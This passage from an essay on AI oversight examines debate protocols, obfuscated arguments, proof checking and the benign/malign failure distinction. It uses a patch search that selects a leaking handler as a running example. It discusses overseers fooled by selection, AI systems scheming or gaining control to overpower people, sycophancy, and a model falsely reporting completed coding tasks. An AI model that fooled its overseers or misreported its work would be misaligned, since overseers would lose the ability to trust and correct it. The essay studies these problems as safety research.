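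Recursive debate is meant to do this for ordinary arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to the patch search. One AI system, the coder, writes a large change to a program, and a second, the reviewer, checks it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, and the coder traces through it to show otherwise. The reviewer then disputes one step, which calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The human judge now only has to check the version number.

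Debate requires two capable systems and several rounds of argument, but the judge doesn't have to read the whole change. It relies on the reviewer's ability to find the flaw.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that debate often fails to expose a flawed argument. When people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong without either knowing which step contains the error.

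Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number that is too hard to factor but that a quick test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always identify the false one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range the same way. They don't expect this trick to defeat a debate, because a judge might learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They found no similar clue in the physics arguments.

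One recipe for an obfuscated argument starts with an answer to defend. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has been allowed to assume many false claims, which make a wrong answer easy to defend.

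Spot checks are reliable only when an argument can survive a few errors. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw ruins it, checking 50 steps at random finds the flaw only 5 per cent of the time. If the argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the same check finds a flaw in a failed argument more than 99 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They think many important decisions have no such argument behind them. Part of the reason, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is that a computation that is short for an AI can become impossibly long when people must be able to judge every step.

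Producing an argument with a hidden flaw doesn't require knowing where the flaw is, so a blind search could produce one by accident. Arguments with obvious errors score badly, which leaves sound arguments and those whose errors nobody has found. Neither a lie detector nor transparency could reveal where the flaw is, because no part of the system contains that information.

### Making the prover find the error

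Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by giving the job of finding the mistake to the prover, the side making the claim. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim until people can judge what is left. If neither side can locate a flaw, the prover can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable, so it earns little reward.

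Suppose a prover splits a claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimator is off by about 0.01.

The paper proves that an honest estimator can, on average, limit a dishonest prover's reward while using a comparable amount of computation. This holds for any strategy the prover uses, whether the prover planned the deception or a search found it by chance. But if the argument was selected as the best of a million, the search counts as part of the prover's computation, and the estimator needs a comparable amount.

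For an honest prover to win, its argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of error in each smaller claim is at most ε, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most

ρ × ε

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 1,000. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, stability no longer guarantees anything about the conclusion.

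The patch is closer to the second case. The paper suggests that a coder could support a program with many tests, so that no single test matters much. Such tests can show that a program usually behaves well, but one forgotten route around the permission check is enough to leak documents. A sound patch may have only a fragile argument in its favour, and the protocol would then reject it.

Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it solved the examples in the original report. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments that are long and fragile from dishonest ones that look the same, and a judge who rejects both has not done that. The protocol is also expensive. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with the number of smaller claims, q, as

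q × 2³^q

so going from two claims per split to ten multiplies it by about 84 million. The current version, from July 2026, also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in the wrong way.

The proof treats people's final judgements as the truth. Someone replying in the discussion of the paper accepted that systematic bias could break the scheme, for example when people use such methods to judge AI-written safety research and would love the new safety schemes to work.

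### Proof checkers

Debate has the most difficulty with arguments in which every step must hold, but these are the easiest for a proof checker because it examines every step. If the checker accepts only valid steps, a search has no errors of judgement to find, however large the search is.

The overseer can still be wrong about what the proof establishes. Christiano's 2018 essay named two obstacles to formally verifying AI systems: it is very hard to prove anything about a complicated model, and it is unclear what to prove. He thought the second looked more like an obstacle nobody could remove, but he hoped partial solutions to both could be combined with other methods.

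Mathematicians largely avoid the second obstacle by settling the statement before the search begins, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. If the search can also write definitions, it may find one that makes the theorem easy to prove, and the checker will accept it. People then have to judge the definitions, as they did with OpenAI's results in August 2026.

The company could ask for a patch with a proof that the service never shows a document unless the permission server has approved the reader. No patch with the catch-all handler could pass. Somebody would first have to describe the service, the server and the programming language formally, which could take far longer than fixing the bug. They would also have to word the requirement carefully, because if any past approval counts, a patch that relies on out-of-date permission decisions passes.

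### Training on what the search finds

A developer can also correct the overseer's mistakes as they come to light. But in a discussion of Christiano's research agenda, a critic argued that a powerful system's own optimization exposes it to unusual inputs. Any output that achieves a difficult goal is strange compared with a random one, and it may be strange in other ways too, so good results on ordinary inputs provide little reassurance.

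Christiano agreed that there would be no reason to expect a model to perform well if developers trained it on ordinary inputs and then ran a strong search against it. But he said that developers would train it on the inputs the search produces and keep training as those inputs change, which would limit the total error over time.

In the patch search, the engineer would learn about the leak and give lower scores to patches with catch-all handlers. The next search might find patches that store old permissions, and she would learn about those too. But she learns about each flaw only after it causes a failure that somebody notices, and until then she keeps rewarding it.

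*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares a powerful AI to a bridge that looks for the weaknesses that would bring it down and hides them from its builders. A blind search also finds weaknesses, in this case in the engineer's judgement, but it leaves the flaw visible in the code. That makes the flaw easier to learn from once somebody sees it.

The company could try to find the failures first by paying testers to attack each patch. Christiano doubted that testing alone would find them all. He imagined that finding the Nth kind of failure might take 2ᴺ seconds. At that rate, the twentieth would take 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. Meanwhile, failures the testers had missed could well turn up in the outside world.

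Christiano acknowledged that his reply fails when a single mistake is irreversible. His example is a system that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. A simpler example is a patch that exposes every user's medical records, which no later training would make private again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise relies on continued training to correct a model's remaining faults only when the stakes are low.

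Christiano hoped to prevent irreversible failures by training models to keep a wide margin around anything catastrophic. Such a model wouldn't have to match human judgement exactly, because it could refuse many harmless actions along with the dangerous ones. Another participant doubted that avoiding catastrophe could be separated from the rest of the AI's work. If an AI is doing something important, its mistakes may all point in the same direction, and many small bad decisions can add up to a large one.

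In the patch search, the company could have set such a margin by refusing every patch that changes what happens when the permission server fails to reply. That would have kept out the catch-all handler, but also every fix for the bug.

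## Benign, malign or neither: the arguments

In the 2018 essay that introduced the categories of benign and malign failure, Christiano admitted that the line between them is "not always crisp". His example, which fits both categories, is a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, he wrote, the result is an "adversarial optimizer" with an incentive to use its intelligence for a purpose at odds with what the person really wants. He conceded that incompetence does systematically disfavour human values in such a system.

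This failure begins like a benign one, because the system lacks information about the person, just as the delivery robot lacks information about snow. The robot drives badly as a result. Here the search still works as well as ever, but its target doesn't account for the missing information.

"Slightly wrong" needs some care, though. Suppose the prediction is never off by more than ε on any strategy. Then

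(quality of the best strategy) − (quality of the chosen one) ≤ 2ε

because the prediction can overrate the chosen strategy by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. An engineer whose scores are never more than 1 point out gets a patch within 2 points of the best, however many drafts she compares. Christiano's concession therefore applies to predictions that are close on most strategies and far off on a few that the search can reach. Since nobody can check a prediction on every strategy, that is the case to plan for.

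### A careless question to an oracle

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, raised a related case while discussing Christiano's definition of alignment. In it, an AI that imitates a human consults a superintelligent question-answering system, or oracle. The imitation means well but isn't very careful, and its questions cause the oracle to perform malign optimization that destroys the world. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation, competence, or both.

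Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, thought the failure was pretty clearly one of competence, because the imitation didn't want the world destroyed and didn't foresee it. Dai replied that once the oracle started its malign optimization, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what its operator wanted. Shah said he had meant only the imitation, and that he wouldn't apply the distinction to the whole system because it has no single motivation. Christiano thought a system with many parts could still be "trying" to do something, and that the human and oracle together are not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions.

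The patch search could likewise be benign, malign, one or the other depending on the circumstances, or a case that the distinction doesn't fit. It is a cleaner test than Dai's oracle, which is assumed to do something malign.

### If the engineer's mistake is the only defect

The argument that the failure is benign goes like this:

1. A malign failure requires intelligence working towards an unintended goal.
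2. The script and the generator have no such goal, and the engineer's goal is the right one.
3. The only thing that went wrong is that the engineer misread the error handling.
4. A misreading by someone who means well is incompetence.

A thought experiment supports the third premise. If the engineer judged every patch perfectly, the same script and thousand drafts would give the company the best patch. By contrast, a robot that takes every parcel to a warehouse of its own choosing would keep doing so no matter how well its owner understood parcels.

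But the engineer's mistake does far more damage when combined with a search. If three drafts in a thousand contain the catch-all handler, the company is more than 300 times as likely to install such a draft after searching through a thousand as after reviewing just one. Her mistake is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself explain the difference.

A defender of the benign verdict can answer that something can cause a failure without being a defect. High speed can turn a small steering error into a fatal crash, but the crash is still the driver's error. If the company chose too large a search, that was a second act of incompetence, and the two together still don't amount to malice.

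If the patch search counts as benign, as that answer holds, then some benign failures systematically disfavour human values. This undermines one of Christiano's reasons for tolerating benign failures, which was that they don't.

### If the search pursues the wrong target

The argument that the failure is malign starts from the script instead of the engineer:

1. The search stays competent throughout, since it reliably finds the highest score.
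2. Its target is the score, which is not the same as quality.
3. A stronger search exploits the difference more, so the harm grows with search power.
4. A failure that worsens as a system gets better at its job is malign.

The third premise is too strong as stated. A stronger search does not cause this harm when the overseer's errors are small everywhere, or when they are independent of quality and have light enough tails. Huang and colleagues also found that selection improved accuracy with three of the four judges they tested.

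The second premise can also be disputed. The company set the script to find the highest score, so it intended the script's target. The script also selects patches by score alone, regardless of any gap between score and quality. If a sound patch scored 96, the script would install that instead, whereas a system with a malign goal would pass over a better patch that didn't serve that goal.

The case for calling the failure malign requires only that some searches, not all, get worse with power, and that nobody can tell which from the scores. The point about indifference is harder to answer, but a search can produce the results of a harmful goal without having one.

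In a March 2018 essay about a powerful but unsafe benchmark system, Christiano described how a model of human approval may give very high scores to some bad outcomes that never came up in training. On average, these outcomes need not be worse than random ones. But to reach the strangest of them, the system must control what it observes, which requires control over its surroundings. The outcomes it can reach will therefore tend to be ones in which it has gained that control.

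Developers could collect ratings for those outcomes and retrain the model. Christiano thought the problem would become serious if the model were very hard to fix. Each correction might then only make it harder for the system to control its observations, until the only method left was to overpower people, even though no one had ever given it a desire for power.

### If it depends on what the search produces

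Christiano's mechanism applies only to plans that act on the world, so it doesn't cover a patch that the engineer rates before anyone runs it. This suggests judging each variant separately. On that view, the faulty patch is a benign failure, a plan that tampers with the vault's camera is close to malign, and a maintenance agent that switches off error reports is malign by any definition, even though the same script could have selected all three.

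The difficulty is that the verdict then depends on the situation as well as the system. Dai asked Christiano when anyone could call the system itself aligned, if the human and oracle are aligned only until the human asks the wrong question. Dai suggested that it might be when people can reasonably expect to keep the system out of situations where its alignment fails. To meet that standard for the patch search, the company would have to know in advance which requests would produce answers that fool the overseer, and with that knowledge it would have little need for the label.

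Still, engineers certify many machines only for certain conditions. A crane has a load limit, which doesn't make its safety certificate meaningless. A search could have a limit too, such as a thousand drafts from a particular generator, for patches but never for agents. But that limit would be hard to set, because an overloaded crane visibly strains or bends, while the engineer's scores keep improving as the search grows.

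### If the distinction is the wrong one

One participant in the discussion of Christiano's definition asked where being wrong about what the user wants ends and optimizing something completely unrelated begins. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers what a person wants from how the person behaves. If its assumptions about human behaviour are wrong, it may infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue it competently. If nobody can say where the line is, then whether an algorithm is aligned by intention depends on how people interpret it as well as on what it does.

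One replacement would be to measure the effect of selection directly:

r = (chance of the failure after selection) ÷ (chance in a single draft)

For an honest mistake in a single draft, r is 1. In a search through a thousand drafts, r is about 320 for the catch-all handler and about 1,000 for a flaw found in one draft in 100,000. Experimenters can estimate r, unlike a motive, when they know which answers are bad.

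A scheming generator that puts a persuasive flaw in every draft also has an r of 1, because selection cannot make the flaw more common. Selection pressure alone therefore cannot distinguish the most malign case from an honest mistake.

Another replacement is to check whether the overseer's mistake explains the choice. Suppose we correct her rating of the winning answer and leave everything else alone. If the system no longer returns that answer, her mistake explains the choice. This test picks out the faulty patch, but it also picks out a single bad draft that she approved by mistake and a schemer's draft.

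Neither measure separates benign failures from malign ones, but both help in choosing a remedy. When r is high, comparing fewer drafts will help. When r is 1 and the flaw is common, the problem is in the generator, and somebody has to find out why it writes such drafts. That requires asking about training and motives, so the measures bring back part of the distinction they were meant to replace.

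### The patch against the original definitions

Christiano's definitions combine several markers. The table scores the catch-all patch on each.

| Marker | Kind of failure it marks | Does the patch search have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is new to the system | Benign | No; catch-all handlers are common in ordinary code |
| The system doesn't know how to handle it | Benign | Yes, if the engineer is part of the system |
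| The behaviour is erratic or serves an outside attacker | Benign | Partly; a new search usually returns the same flaw, but attackers can use it |
| The effect is like that of a security vulnerability | Benign | Yes |
| The system stays competent | Malign | Yes, if the engineer is not part of the system |
| Its intelligence serves an unintended goal | Malign | Disputed; the whole search pursues a faulty score, but no component wants anything |
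| The result favours goals that AI systems tend to pursue | Malign | No; the leak benefits no AI system |
| The result systematically disfavours human values | Malign | Yes, wherever the engineer mistakes harm for merit |
| The failure threatens humanity without any other dangerous technology | Malign | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from where to draw the system's boundary. If the system includes the engineer, it was aiming for a sound patch and misjudged one, so the failure sounds benign. The failure sounds malign if she is left out, since the remaining system was told to find a high score and did so perfectly. Christiano's definitions don't settle where the boundary goes, and they don't have to for most AI systems, such as the delivery robot, whose competence doesn't depend on who is rating it.

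The definitions also treat harm to human values and gains for AI systems as one effect. The patch search harms human values without benefiting any AI system. The harm still follows a pattern, because selection favors the qualities the engineer checks well at the expense of those she checks badly. If she is good at spotting slow code and bad at spotting leaks, the company will get fast patches that leak.

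### Rewarding behaviour "because it is bad"

Christiano proposed a safer alternative to his benchmark. The alternative relied on a notion of "bad" behaviour that he hadn't yet defined, though incorrigible behaviour was his leading candidate. One condition was that the system must never reward behaviour "because it is bad". Bad behaviour might then get through by accident, but nothing would push the system towards it.

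The patch search seems to meet this condition. The engineer rewards the thorough-looking error handling, and the leak itself earns no points.

In the vault case, by contrast, a plan that replaces the camera's picture gets a good rating only because of the tampering. Without it, the owner would see an empty pedestal. The condition therefore separates two cases that both involve a blind search, which the original definitions do not.

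But it does so only on one description of the flaw. The handler looks thorough because it catches every error and carries on, and this also causes the leak. If that counts as the bad behaviour, the engineer rewards bad behaviour after all.

A stricter version avoids the problem by removing every harmful draft from the pile and checking whether the top score falls. In the patch search it falls from 95 to 90, so allowing harmful drafts raises the top score by 5 points, whatever the engineer's reasons. If a harmless draft also scored 95, allowing harmful ones would not raise the top score. But somebody has to know which drafts are harmful, which is possible in an experiment with known answers but not in the engineer's work.

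In a later debate about supervising AI, Christiano defined a bad action more narrowly, as one that the AI knows people wouldn't like on reflection. He hoped that supervision would predictably give such actions a low reward. If the model that drafted the patch doesn't know about the leak, the patch isn't bad in this sense. Supervision could then work as he hoped and still let the patch through.

### Aiming for corrigible behaviour

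Christiano hoped to draw a sharper line between benign and malign by aiming for corrigible behaviour instead of optimal behaviour, though he called this highly speculative. A corrigible system is disposed to keep its users informed and able to correct it.

This handles the example in his concession well. Dai described a person at the top of HCH who, meaning to help, might ask for a good approximation of the user's utility function and then for the action that maximises it. That is the search that turns a small misunderstanding into an adversarial optimizer. A corrigible assistant would instead consider what the user wants it to do now, including whether the user would want to be asked.

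The script in the patch search has no dispositions, so corrigibility can apply only to what it produces. One could call a failure benign if people can still notice and reverse it, and malign if it takes that ability away. By that test, the faulty patch looks benign because the company can read the code and remove it, while the plan that tampers with the vault's camera looks malign.

But careless catch-all handlers often discard the error without recording it. If this one does, the company's logs will contain no trace of the failed permission checks, and the leak may go unnoticed for years. A single missing line of code would move the patch from one category to the other, without any change in the search or in anyone's motives. The distinction is sharper and tracks something that matters, but it no longer separates incompetence from misdirected intelligence.

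Christiano also argued that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time, because it will help its users find and fix its defects. Developers then wouldn't need to get every detail right. Critics have replied that nobody can yet measure the motive behind an action, so training might not push a system in the right direction. They also doubt that corrigibility would emerge just from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

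Whatever its merits for agents, the argument doesn't apply to a blind search, because nothing in the search wants to be corrected. An evolutionary search may even compound the engineer's errors, since each round builds on whatever the engineer overrated in the last.

### Whether incompetence can wait

The label matters partly because it affects which problems people work on. Shah argued in 2018 that researchers should separate motivation from competence by first building an AI that tries to do what people want and then making it good at that. He preferred this to the usual approach of first defining the desired behaviour and then optimizing for it.

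Shah favoured the separation mainly because it isolates the most urgent problem. The mistakes of an AI that is trying to help seemed to him much less likely to cause human extinction, although such an AI might build a successor that isn't trying to help. He also thought a slightly wrong motive might not matter much, whereas a slightly wrong definition can lead to very bad outcomes under strong optimization. He found some grounds for hope in people, since he could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him but not one who could work out the optimal behaviour for his goals. He acknowledged that the approach was informal and that little work had been done on it.

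Dai found the separation useful but denied that all the urgent problems are about motivation. Even a well-motivated AI might fail to protect people's values from manipulation by other AIs, or damage those values itself. While sincerely trying to work out how to improve the world, it could in effect be searching for inputs on which human judgement fails, and so fool its overseer without intending to. If asked for help with philosophy, it could produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

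Shah answered that a well-motivated AI would probably realise it should help people understand their values, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. He was less optimistic about protecting people from manipulation, but thought that problem was further away. Dai wondered how an AI could tell which actions are irreversible and high-impact before it knows what matters. To someone who thinks preventing space colonization is all-important, almost any other use of resources is an irreversible loss.

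Christiano, whose definition had started the discussion, partly conceded. He regretted writing that the problems he left out were much less urgent, and said that definitions shouldn't settle priorities. He still thought that working on the corruption of human values was perhaps ten times less important than working on motivation, and he was happy with about ten times as many people working on motivation.

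The patch search supports Dai's narrow point that classing a failure as incompetence doesn't show how much harm it could do or how soon. But Shah's answer is somewhat persuasive when an AI system decides how to search. Unlike a script, an AI that was both well-motivated and aware of the effects of selection could compare fewer drafts, or warn the engineer to be more suspicious of the winner of a large search.

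### Misalignment and mistakes at Google DeepMind

Seven years later, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) drew a similar line in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from AI. The paper separates misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, from mistakes, in which the system doesn't know that its outputs will cause harm. Its other two risk areas are misuse by people and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and systems.

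One definition of misalignment uses the word "know" very broadly. Under it, an output is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers wouldn't endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. It counts even if the model can't put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe to read it from the model's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world, as when an AI jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral.

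This definition covers more than models that intend to deceive. A model that flatters users because raters preferred answers they agreed with is misaligned, even if it doesn't plan to flatter anyone. The model that habitually writes catch-all handlers because reviewers rewarded them is misaligned in the same way.

Whether the blind patch search counts as misaligned depends on details that don't seem to deserve so much weight. If a probe could detect, inside the generator, that the handler lets anyone read the documents, the reason is intrinsic and the patch is a case of misalignment. If the generator contains no such information, the patch looks like a mistake. But if the company replaces the engineer with a model trained on her ratings, her errors become faulty training data, which is one of the paper's two kinds of intrinsic reason. The same drafts with the same scores could therefore produce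 a patch that counts as a mistake when the engineer does the scoring and as misalignment when the model does.

Shah and colleagues group risks into areas by which precautions help. They say that these areas overlap and don't form a strict classification, so a borderline case doesn't refute the grouping. When a case falls in more than one area, they advise combining the precautions.

More importantly, the rest of the plan leaves out mistakes, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering such as testing can greatly reduce the risk when there is no adversary. Search undermines that reasoning because it makes a failure more common than it was in testing. Testers who examine 1,000 random drafts will almost certainly miss a flaw that occurs once in 100,000, but a large enough search will find it.

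Some of their other advice holds up better. They point out that defences built to withstand attackers should also stop mistakes, and a check that no attacker can get past would also stop a blind search. They also recommend keeping AI out of extremely high-stakes situations and verifying its actions before it carries them out, though the verifier must not share the engineer's blind spot.

They propose informed oversight to address misalignment. An overseer can rule out misalignment if she knows everything the AI knew when it produced an output and always endorses outputs correctly. Discussions of deception concentrate on the first requirement, but the overseer in the patch search fails to meet the second.

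### Safety research with errors nobody planted

The same problem could affect research meant to make AI safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. The agents' results and human work feed into an overall assessment of whether the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. The researchers argue that this assessment could be convincing but catastrophically wrong even if the agents aren't scheming to sabotage the work.

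Much alignment research depends on judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how well an honesty test predicts real-world behaviour. Training on human approval therefore favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

An example shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 research reports contain an error, and reviewers can detect 100 of them. After the reviewers reject those, 10 of the remaining 900 reports are wrong. The error rate has fallen from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent, so review has worked well. But the same reviewers could read all 900 again and find nothing. If agents learn from the approved reports, they also learn from the errors the reviewers missed.

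Bowkis and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur even when every individual report is correct. For example, ten papers might each provide evidence against scheming while relying on the same assumption about how models behave. If scheming starts out as likely as not and each paper halves the odds, ten independent papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would have come out the same way whether or not the model was scheming, the chance of scheming is about 9 per cent. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would therefore underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about ninety.

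In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Here, an overconfident assessment could lead to the deployment of a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. A failure that was not itself malign would then have caused a malign one. Christiano's definition of alignment had already allowed for this, since he listed accidentally building an unaligned AI among the errors an aligned assistant might make.

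The argument is mostly conceptual, and although it assumes no scheming, it doesn't rule out all deception. Bowkis and colleagues count an agent as scheming only if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Part of their evidence that models already make such errors is that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of trials. These false claims may not be scheming, but they aren't clearly an innocent accident of selection either.

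They propose experiments that could separate these explanations better. In one, non-experts use oversight methods to judge work that experts can check, so the right answer would be known. In another, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team tries to find them with AI help. Because the second experiment deliberately includes a deceiver, researchers would also need to run it with papers in which nobody had hidden anything to measure the effect of selection alone.
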